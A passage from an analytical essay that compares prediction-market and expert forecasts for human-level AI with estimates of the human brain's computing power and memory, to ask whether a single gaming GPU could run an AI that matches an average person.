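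The stricter Metaculus question, about "general AI", also requires general robotic capabilities, according to the criteria Longterm Wiki quotes. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) uses the exam in which an AI competes against three graduate students, and Manifold has a version of that question with a 2030 deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

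| Forecast | What the AI has to match | Value | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | A college-educated person on four set tasks | September 2027 | About 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 |
| General AI | Tasks that at least some humans can do, including robotics | November 2030 | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 |
| Parity before 2030 | Graduate students in a two-hour exam | 74% | 32 traders, May 2026 |
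| Parity before 2040 | Graduate students in a two-hour exam | 96% | About 2,800 forecasters, November 2025 |
| Expert panel | A 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | The institute's panel, April and May 2026 |

The panel gave its dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The median panellist sees an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

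The dates in the table are up to 23 years apart, and much of the difference must come from the definitions. A machine could beat the average accountant, lawyer and programmer and still fail the institute's test, which requires it to outperform about nine in ten people in each profession. That makes 2050 a poor guide to when an AI will overtake an average person. But the groups of forecasters differ too, and nobody has asked both groups to use the same definition, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap is real disagreement.

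September 2027 is more relevant, but it isn't a firm lower limit either. The SAT requirement in the weakly general question is too hard for an average adult, and the forecast also includes the time until somebody runs all four tests on one system. An AI could overtake the average person on most written tasks well before it met those conditions. If an AI meets them in September 2027, and single-GPU models lag by the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI estimates for a top gaming card, a single-GPU model would meet them in 2028.

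The forecasters are far from certain. The middle half of their forecasts for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, and for general AI from March 2028 to October 2036. The first of those dates has already passed, so about a quarter of the combined forecast for weakly general AI falls on past dates, even though no system has been officially confirmed as qualifying. Some forecasters may believe that a system already qualifies and is awaiting confirmation, while others have presumably not updated an old prediction.

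These medians can also move quickly. In late July 2026, the same Metaculus list showed August 2028 and October 2032, so in about three months one date moved a year earlier and the other moved two years earlier.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of parity before 2040 but only 5% on Haiku's question. This suggests they think human-level AI is almost certain by 2040 but that $100,000 is very unlikely to be enough to train it. The comparison is loose because only 13 people answered Haiku's question.

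People who bet money on AGI are often betting on whether a company will announce it. The Information, apparently writing in late 2025, reported that the two biggest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. A company may announce AGI to attract investors, or keep quiet about it for legal reasons, so these prices only partly reflect what the AI can do. The same article reported that Manifold gave even odds of AGI by around 2036, about five years later than Metaculus' current median for general AI.

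### Forecasts by named people

Ahmad Osman, founder and chief executive of Osmantic, which helps people and firms run AI on their own machines, has made the most specific forecast about a single gaming card. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk in mid-2026, Osman (2026) predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 within roughly 18 months, by late 2027. He called this forecast conservative.

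GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 372 GB, nearly 12 times the card's memory. Osman expects somebody to release a model that is just as good but small enough to fit on the card.

His main reason is the "densing law", a pattern that researchers reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. As Osman summarises it, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every three and a half months. He says his calculation gives 17 months but doesn't show the steps, which are easy to reconstruct. Seventeen months contain nearly five halvings, which would shrink 744 billion parameters to about 26 billion. That is almost exactly the size of Qwen 3.6 27B, which he cites as the best evidence of recent progress. A model that size fits on the card at 4 bits per parameter, with room for a long context.

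The calculation works if the halving continues at that rate and applies to everything GLM-5.2 can do. The conference's written version of Osman's talk adds the caveat that the researchers' measurements of 51 open models on five benchmarks don't establish a schedule for future models or for long jobs such as writing software with an AI agent. It also qualifies his best example, that Qwen 3.6 27B beats a Qwen model 15 times its size. The smaller model does win on some coding tests, but the larger one still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

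Osman named no benchmark for "GLM-5.2 class", so people may well disagree at the end of 2027 about whether he was right. He says that in December 2025 he predicted that a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one RTX PRO 6000, and that this "happened by March". He again named no test, and he is the only judge of whether that prediction came true. He also has an interest in the answer, since his company benefits when customers buy their own hardware and he owns a lot of GPUs. He ended the talk by asking the audience whether they should buy one.

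The forecast doesn't mention people. It is relevant to this question only if GLM-5.2 is already smarter than the average person, and Osman gives no evidence about whether it is.

A commentator who posts as Key Tryer also forecast what a single consumer GPU could do, predicting in 2025 that a top card in 2035 will be able to train a system at GPT-5's level in a few days. Jessica Taylor includes the prediction in her yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, but quotes no reason for the date. A card that can train such a system could almost certainly run it, so the prediction implies that one gaming card will run a GPT-5-level model by 2035 at the latest. That date looks very cautious for running such a model but extremely bold for training one.

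In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the remaining problems in reaching AGI were difficult but solvable and that, on balance, "it just feels like a decade to me". He presented this as an intuition, and it applied to AGI on any hardware. At the time, he ran a company that teaches people about AI, so he had less to gain from an early date than someone who sells chips or models.

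In the same interview, Karpathy argued that current models memorise too much and that this knowledge hinders them when they face something unfamiliar. He said researchers should aim for a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the ability to reason but drops most of the facts. If he is right, a very capable model could be much smaller than today's best ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that carrying unnecessary facts uses extra computing power but doubts that knowledge does any harm. He says that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and far less knowledge would in effect be rather dumb.

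Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post on 5 August 2025 that "someday soon" something "smarter than the smartest person you know" would be running on a device in your pocket (reproduced in Turing Post, 2025). The timing is vague, but the standard is far above an average person, and a phone is much weaker than a gaming PC. If he is right, a single GPU will presumably have passed the average person before then.

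Altman gave no year or reason in his post. OpenAI had just released two open-weight models that people could install on their own machines, and it was also developing a hardware device. BGR's *Sam Altman Seems To Be Teasing GPT-5 Powering OpenAI's Hardware* treats the post as a teaser for that device, which it expected in late 2026. Siegler, a technology writer, thought "someday" might mean that OpenAI eventually aimed to run the AI on the device itself, but not in the first version. OpenAI had good reason to make its upcoming device sound remarkable, so the post is closer to advertising than to a forecast.

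Taylor's collection also includes a 2025 prediction by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that by 2026 an AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and cheaper than a person. He set no limit on hardware, and an AI that is cheap to use doesn't necessarily run on one GPU, because a data centre shared by many customers can also be cheap per task. Mostaque has built his career on AI companies and would benefit if people believed him.

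### How far to trust the numbers

Crowd forecasts work best when many people take part and have a reason to be careful. The head of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, checked this on Kalshi and Polymarket in an article for Asterisk (2026). Of about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026, the analysis kept the 6,797 that could in principle be useful to somebody. Markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but the amount of trading made no clear difference among shorter ones.

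The article's example of thin trading is Kalshi's markets on Covid cases and vaccines, which averaged $8,000 each. Its author considers that too little for their forecasts to be credible. One market put the chance of German cases passing a certain level at 3%. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level. The markets about single-GPU models and cheap AGI have attracted at most a few hundred units of play money.

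This evidence also has limits. The author sells AI-generated forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, and used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus. The article doesn't compare real-money markets with Manifold or Metaculus, because too few of their questions overlapped. Its sample covers only 26 months, so it doesn't show whether even heavy trading would make a forecast for 2040 accurate.

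A badly wrong price on a distant question can last for years because correcting it may earn traders less than other bets. Suppose a trader in November 2025 was sure that Metaculus' 5% was right, not Manifold's 56%. The trader could buy NO for 44 mana and expect to get back 95 on average in January 2040. That more than doubles the stake, but over 14 years it comes to less than 6% a year, and many short bets on Manifold offer more. The trader could sell at a profit sooner only if other people came to agree and Manifold's probability fell.

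Vague criteria make things worse, because traders have to guess how a judge will rule as well as what AI will do. On the market about a "generally educated human", one trader wrote that the word "smart" no longer meant anything specific. Metaculus avoids much of this problem with detailed criteria, but its forecasters have still been wrong about the date. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023) reports that in July 2023 they expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in early 2020. January 2026 passed without it, and the current median forecast is 20 months later.

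The median forecast moved a long way in the right direction, from around 2050 to the mid-2020s, and the remaining delay may be due as much to the requirement to play an old Atari game as to any lack of intelligence. But a median that can move by 25 years in three and a half years is not precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2029.

Individual predictions about small systems are easier to check because they usually have shorter deadlines. Taylor reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress. She points out that this is partly a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. In 2025, a forecaster called Testingthewaters predicted that within six months a new line of research would produce a small model that matched GPT-4 and kept learning as it went, which Taylor marked false. Taylor herself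 made at least one mistake in the other direction, underestimating how quickly models would learn to solve a certain kind of word puzzle.

The most useful case is a specific prediction made in 2024 by a commentator called teortaxesTex. He predicted that by the third quarter of 2025, models about as capable as o3, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model when he wrote, would fit into 256 GB of GPU memory and write more than 40 tokens a second. He thought this depended mostly on whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had the computing power and the political will to train and publish such a model.

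Taylor's verdict was "False, but close". DeepSeek V3.1, which came out in time, scored below o3 according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same as o3, but came out in the fourth quarter. The predicted ability therefore arrived only a few months late.

However, she doesn't mention memory or speed in her verdict, and the memory condition is the one that matters for a single GPU. Both DeepSeek models have about 671 billion parameters, so each takes up roughly 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Fitting one into the 256 GB in the prediction would mean storing it at about 3 bits per parameter, which would lower its quality and leave almost no room for context. A Blackwell Ultra chip, with 288 GB, could just about hold that version, but 256 GB is eight times the memory of a gaming card.

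## Estimates from the computing power of the human brain

The oldest reason to think that a single GPU is enough hardware to match a person is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If someone can work out how much computation a brain does, and a GPU can do more, then the GPU should be able to match a brain once the right software exists.

The brain shows how much computing power would be enough for human-level intelligence, but a better design might need less. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, explains this with a bridge in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his own longer study. A builder who wonders how many bricks a bridge needs can count the bricks in an existing one, though fewer might do. If the existing bridge is steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. Brains pose the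 same problem because they are made of cells, not transistors. Everyone who uses the method has to choose how to convert between the two, and the best-known results range from 1e14 to 1e21 operations per second (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion).

The method gives about the same estimate for an average adult as for a genius, because their brains have roughly the same number of cells and connections.

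### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job better than that of most of the brain. A million nerve fibres carry its output, each signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and he knew that robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

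100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

Moravec put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's, which gave an estimate of 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, he compared this with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3e12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

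Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate motion, and it adapts to different lighting. Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he put the brain at 1e12 operations per second in the 1970s, by comparing switching in brains and circuits, and at 1e13 in the 1980s, by scaling up from the retina according to the number of neurons. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold to 1e14 without any change in the figure for the retina.

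Moravec expected a machine with this much power to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. In 2004 he put the date at about 2030.

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2e16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he said personal computers would reach that level around 2020. He wasn't worried about errors in the estimate because a tenfold error would shift the date by just over three years if computing power per dollar doubled every year, as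 he thought it did.

Kurzweil has since given two figures for how much computing power a dollar buys. He told Science Friday that it buys 135 billion calculations per second, while Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives half a trillion. He quotes a 75-quadrillion-fold increase since 1939 with both figures, but only the half-trillion figure fits it. At these rates, $1,000 buys 1.35e14 or 5e14 calculations per second. Hardware therefore reached Moravec's target on time or slightly early, but fell short of Kurzweil's 2e16 by a factor of 40 to 150.

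Even these figures may overstate how much computing power people can buy. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's latest book, notes that the last two points on Kurzweil's price chart are Google chips that customers can only rent. The blogger calculates from the same chart that computing power per dollar rises tenfold about every five years. At that rate, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's original figure of 2e16 between about 2031 and 2034.

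The result is similar for gaming cards. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered about 8e14 FLOP/s per $1,000 in its fastest 4-bit arithmetic. At autumn 2026 prices, it offers roughly 2e14, which is still above Moravec's target.

According to the blogger, Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power, from 1e16 in 2005 to 1e14 in the new book. In the Science Friday interview, he said he had figured on about 1e12. Predicting when hardware will match the brain is much easier if the forecaster can lower the estimate a hundredfold.

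Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate than his forecast for speed. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100 terabytes (TB) in total. Computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and he expected that ratio to hold, but GPUs have much less memory for their speed. The RTX 5090 has more than enough raw speed to meet his estimate, but its 32 GB of memory is about 3,000 times too small.

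### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares four ways of estimating the answer. He counts a computer as matching the brain if it can do any cognitive task a human brain can.

He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals brain cells send each other. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along a branching fibre to its synapses with other neurons. Each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Other processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only if they change the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry.

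The main calculation multiplies three ranges:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

One operation per spike is enough for a simple model in which the spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. Working out whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s, which for 100 billion neurons also comes to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other kinds of signal add little because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise.

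Carlsmith's estimate differs from Kurzweil's mainly because of the firing rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection. Carlsmith's rate is 200 to 2,000 times lower because most neurons are silent most of the time.

His other methods give a much wider spread:

| Method | What it does | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Counts signals between cells | 1e13 to 1e17 |
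| Functional, from the retina | Scales up from programs that imitate the retina | 1e12 to 1e15, or 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Scales up from a program that classifies images | Up to 3e17 |
| Limit | Finds the most arithmetic that physics allows on 20 watts | 1e19 to 7e21 |
| Communication | Compares how brains and computers move data | 1e14 or less, or 1e16 to 3e17 |

The lower range for the retina is based on Moravec's edge detection, and the higher range is based on neural networks that predict how the retina's cells will fire. These networks are more accurate than edge detection, but they may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

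For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with a program that can classify an image with 1e9 operations. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. To estimate the whole brain's computation, he then guesses what share of the brain does this task and how much more computation the program would need to do it as well as people. His high-end guesses are 0.003% to 0.03% of the brain and 1,000 times more computation, which give 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

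The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so 20 watts can power only a limited amount of it. However, the brain might get its results while erasing very few bits, in which case the limit wouldn't apply.

Estimates from the communication method disagree. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a data-centre GPU that does up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got a figure at least 100 times higher. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate.

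Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. One RTX 5090 is rated at more than 1e15 FLOP/s for 4-bit arithmetic, though that speed is only relevant if 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough.

Carlsmith warns against reading his numbers this way. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep all its arithmetic units busy, which a GPU running a language model for one person lacks. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who couldn't store the 10,000 TB of synaptic strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Carlsmith also says that his choice of experts may have favoured people who give low estimates.

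### Byrnes's case for one gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues for the low end of each range in Carlsmith's calculation. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15 because he traces the larger figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times. He thinks the firing rate is closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike per second, and he uses a range of 1e13 to 1e14 spikes across synapses per second for the whole brain. He counts one operation for each of these spikes, partly because one plausible model of the processing involves only simple AND and OR logic. That gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s.

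Byrnes then argues that the real requirement is much lower, because this calculation estimates what it takes to simulate the brain's parts, while an AI only needs to do the brain's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a PC a thousand times faster, although people in the 1990s had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs using less exact imitations of the console.

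He guesses that understanding the brain's methods would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he gives no justification for the number. If he is right, the requirement falls to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s. He doesn't rely on this reduction, and compares a very conservative upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s with the RTX 4090's 8.3e13.

A reasonable objection is that evolution has given the brain intricate machinery that programmers will struggle to copy. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. Moravec points out in his paper that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, so a full description of whatever evolution built into the brain at birth can't be very long.

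#### How much a brain remembers

Memory is the more original part of the argument. Byrnes supposes that about 10% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge that language models also have, such as vocabulary, grammar and celebrity gossip. He then compares that part of the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he thinks would compress to about 100 GB without much loss.
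2. He guesses that it knows 100 times more of this material than any person does, so a person's share should fit in 1 GB.
3. If that 1 GB takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB.

He rounds this to under 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB. As a rough check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 GB. He thinks that rate may be too high.

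The brain would then hold only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes offers some explanations for this apparent waste. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so one fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the image, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

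The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so it could go through all 10 GB a hundred times a second. People probably don't search everything they know for every thought, because if they did, nobody would need a hint to remember something. Byrnes therefore doubts that bandwidth will be the bottleneck.

#### His probabilities and corrections

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 is enough to run an AGI at von Neumann's level and human speed. If so, the same card should easily be enough for an AI as smart as an average person. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC bought in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. He assumes in both cases that working software exists.

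Allowing for a decade of hardware improvements and one-fifth the speed raises his probability by only ten points, so most of his doubt must be about errors too large for another decade of progress to fix. He thinks the most likely one is that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain a huge amount of computation, and will make up for it with brute force. The Metaculus median at the time was 3e17 FLOP/s, which would take about 3,600 RTX 4090s.

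In June 2024, Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the books would take about 3 GB if Peek's brain stored them as compressed text, and possibly much more if it didn't. He no longer felt safe with 10 GB as the upper limit for a human brain, so he raised it to 100 GB.

Byrnes also corrects for the difference between a brain's storage capacity and the useful information in it. A brain may keep track of a huge number of hypotheses that are almost certainly wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Tracking them takes a lot of space during learning but adds little to what the person knows. Byrnes expects it to matter less than 1% of the time when an AGI is running.

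He left both probabilities unchanged, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. That is hard to accept for the memory estimate, because 10 GB fits easily in the RTX 4090's 24 GB, but 100 GB is slightly too much even for the 96 GB workstation card. His argument therefore no longer shows that a human-level system fits on the RTX 4090. He could still be right, since 100 GB is his upper limit and an AI doesn't need Peek's memory to be as intelligent as other people.

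### Could much less be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks human-level AI needs far less computing power than a gaming card provides. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

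Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. According to Moravec, an expensive workstation in the mid-1990s ran about 1e8 instructions per second, a millionth of his estimate for a human brain. He thought a machine of that speed had about the mental power of a housefly.

One objection to the 286, from a commenter whom Byrnes cites, is that handling live video takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which is already more than the chip can do. The 286 also can't use more than 16 MB of memory. Byrnes doubts that enough knowledge of the world could fit in that space, and the chip is probably too slow to work out missing facts as needed.

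Christiano uses chess to make a more moderate case for doing better than the brain. A program far simpler than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any human, though people once assumed that the game demanded all of a person's intelligence. Byrnes roughly estimates that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but he doesn't know how much better. He says it is conceivable that a mind no more powerful than a crow's could outdo people at science if somebody designed it for that purpose.

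Chess has fixed rules and a small board, but an average person deals with an enormous variety of situations. An efficient solution to one narrow problem doesn't show how much computing power a machine would need to handle that variety.

### Could it take much more?

Most objections to Byrnes's estimate concern memory. One commenter, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models, counts 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and allots one byte to each connection, for a total of 68 TB. That is nearly 7,000 times Byrnes's original 10 GB, and would fill the memory of about 2,100 RTX 5090s or 236 Blackwell Ultra chips.

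The engineer's estimate for speed is easier to meet than his estimate for memory. He assumes every connection is updated 1,000 times a second, which takes 6.8e16 operations per second, or 17 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips. He thinks two or three machines with 16 chips each would be more realistic, but even three would have only about 5% of the memory he calculates is needed.

His case depends partly on a claim that every unit processing a patch of an image needs its own copy of the program. A GPU doesn't seem to need to store all these copies, because image-recognition networks routinely keep one set of parameters in memory and apply it to every patch. This is one of the savings Byrnes has in mind.

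Another commenter accepts that the brain's useful information may be compact but argues that compact storage takes more computation to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space but has to use all of its parameters to compute a single point. If the scene is stored in a larger format, a program can look the point up in a few steps. By this argument, the brain uses its many synapses to save computation, and an AI that stored the same knowledge in 10 GB would need far more than 1e14 FLOP/s.

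Byrnes tested this idea against GPT-3. Running the model forwards and backwards once takes about 3e11 operations. If this pass corresponds to one thought lasting 0.3 seconds, the language areas of the cortex would use 3e12 operations for it, ten times as many. So the brain doesn't seem to gain any computing efficiency from its size. The commenter recalculated and got 8e11 for GPT-3 and between 3e11 and 3e12 for the brain, which makes them roughly equal. He thinks the brain's real advantage is that it learns language from at least 100 times less text.

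If so, the extra synapses may matter more for learning than for using what one has already learned. They would still matter in a comparison with people, who learn new things all the time. Byrnes considers continuous learning essential to a real AGI.

#### Sparse activity on a GPU

The same commenter argues that a GPU's advertised speed overstates how fast it could run a brain-like system. GPUs reach that speed by multiplying large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and few neurons fire at any moment, so a grid that represents the brain is mostly zeros, and the GPU spends most of its time multiplying by them. He estimates that a brain model that needs 1e14 useful operations per second would take about 1e17 operations per second when run this way.

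Memory bandwidth is also a problem. If the GPU has to read about one byte for every useful operation, the model needs 1e14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 1e12, so the model would need 100 cards even if the arithmetic took no time. *The Dimensionality Gap*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, similarly argues that brain-like computation suits ordinary chips so badly that AGI may need a different kind of hardware.

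These are good reasons not to simulate a brain on a gaming card, but they don't apply to an AI that gets the same results by different methods. Language models already consist of large, dense matrices because their designers chose a form that GPUs handle well.

#### The high-cost estimate

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the brain's computing power at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that the top of this range, 1e21 FLOP/s, is necessary.

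They give an 80% probability that an AI needs between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times as much computation as a brain. Even the bottom of this range is 1e16 FLOP/s, about six times the peak speed of an RTX 5090. If they split the remaining 20% evenly above and below the range, they give one such card less than a 10% chance of being fast enough, while Byrnes gives a slower card a 75% chance.

However, they ask about cost, specifically whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They calculate that computers provide about 100,000 times less computation per dollar than a brain, and they expect better hardware to narrow that gap by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years. This would leave AI about 1,000 times too expensive unless it needs much less computation than a brain. Assuming the software problems are already solved, they put the chance of meeting the target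 at 16%.

An AI could meet the limit of $25 an hour and still be far too large for one GPU. Byrnes notes that in early 2023 people could rent eight A100 data-centre GPUs for less than $10 an hour, so $25 would have paid for at least 20. The target is stricter in another way, because the AI has to do almost every job, including physical ones, which is more than an average person can do.

### The assumption that matters most

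The disputed inputs don't matter equally:

| Input | Low value | High value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Saving from copying the brain's methods instead of its cells | None | 100-fold | 100 |
| Loss from running sparse activity on a GPU | None | 1,000-fold | 1,000 |
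| Memory needed | 10 GB | 68 TB | 6,800 |

The gap is largest for memory, and a shortage of memory is also a more serious problem than a shortage of speed. An AI can still take a written test on a card that is ten times too slow, but a card with thousands of times too little memory can't hold the AI at all. The rest of the computer could store the missing data, but passing 68 TB to a gaming card at 64 GB/s would take almost 18 minutes, whereas Byrnes supposes that a thought takes about a third of a second.

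The answer therefore depends most on whether an AI has to store a separate number for every synapse. If it does, no single GPU on sale in 2026 comes close to having enough memory. If it only has to store what a person knows, one GPU might be enough. The argument about speed also depends largely on this assumption, because the 1,000-fold loss on sparse activity applies only to a system that copies the brain's wiring.

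The case for compact storage is stronger. Nobody has shown that intelligence requires the brain's particular wiring, and language models already store far more facts than any person does, with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Byrnes also reasonably asks what the extra terabytes would contain, since he believes that existing programs for recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots would each compress to under a gigabyte.

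But Byrnes's figure of 10 GB depends on his guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times more than a person. If the true ratio were 10, the same calculation would give 100 GB, too much for any gaming card. If GPT-3 knew only as much as a person, the result would be 1 TB, more than a Blackwell Ultra chip holds. One commenter also objects that the comparison assumes what Byrnes needs to prove, namely that a 2022 language model already contains everything necessary for human-level language. Measurements of how much a model can store per parameter are a better basis for the estimate than this comparison.

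### Why the method gives no date

Moravec treated a hardware forecast as a forecast about AI because he had watched programs for reading print and recognising speech improve whenever researchers got faster computers. He concluded that computing power determined how fast AI improved, but he still expected human-level AI to arrive later than affordable hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected computers running at 1e14 instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after his latest date for a $1,000 machine of that speed.

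Kurzweil also called hardware necessary but not sufficient. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected in his 2005 book that people would learn to write the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models that learned from enormous amounts of text, so most progress has come from methods other than reverse-engineering the brain.

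People have also long thought that the hardware was good enough. Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers, which did about a million instructions per second, could already run a human-level AI. McCarthy joked that all it needed was theoretical breakthroughs from two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Software can also lag far behind the hardware that runs it because training a program can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 1e10 operations to label one picture but took 1e19, a billion times more, to train. A gaming card may therefore be able to run a program that nobody can yet afford to train. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he suggested that large computers in a factory would do the learning and then copy the results into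 many small robots.

Byrnes doubts that training will need so much computation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he expects a new kind of AI that improves on language models and takes remarkably little computation to train. He thinks this AI might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with 30 person-years of research or less. That estimate covers only the progress after somebody has the right idea, so it doesn't predict when anyone will have it.

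Low estimates of the brain's computing power remove one reason to expect a late date. If Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is about right and memory isn't an obstacle, suitable hardware is already on sale, so the forecast doesn't need to allow time for faster chips. But Byrnes's 75% would be just as reasonable whether the software arrived in 2027 or 2060.

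## How much knowledge and reasoning fit in one GPU's memory

Byrnes's memory estimate depends on a guess about how much more GPT-3 knows than a person does. What a person knows is very hard to measure. Researchers can measure what a model knows more easily, by training it on invented facts that appear nowhere else and working out how much of the information it has stored.

### Bits per parameter

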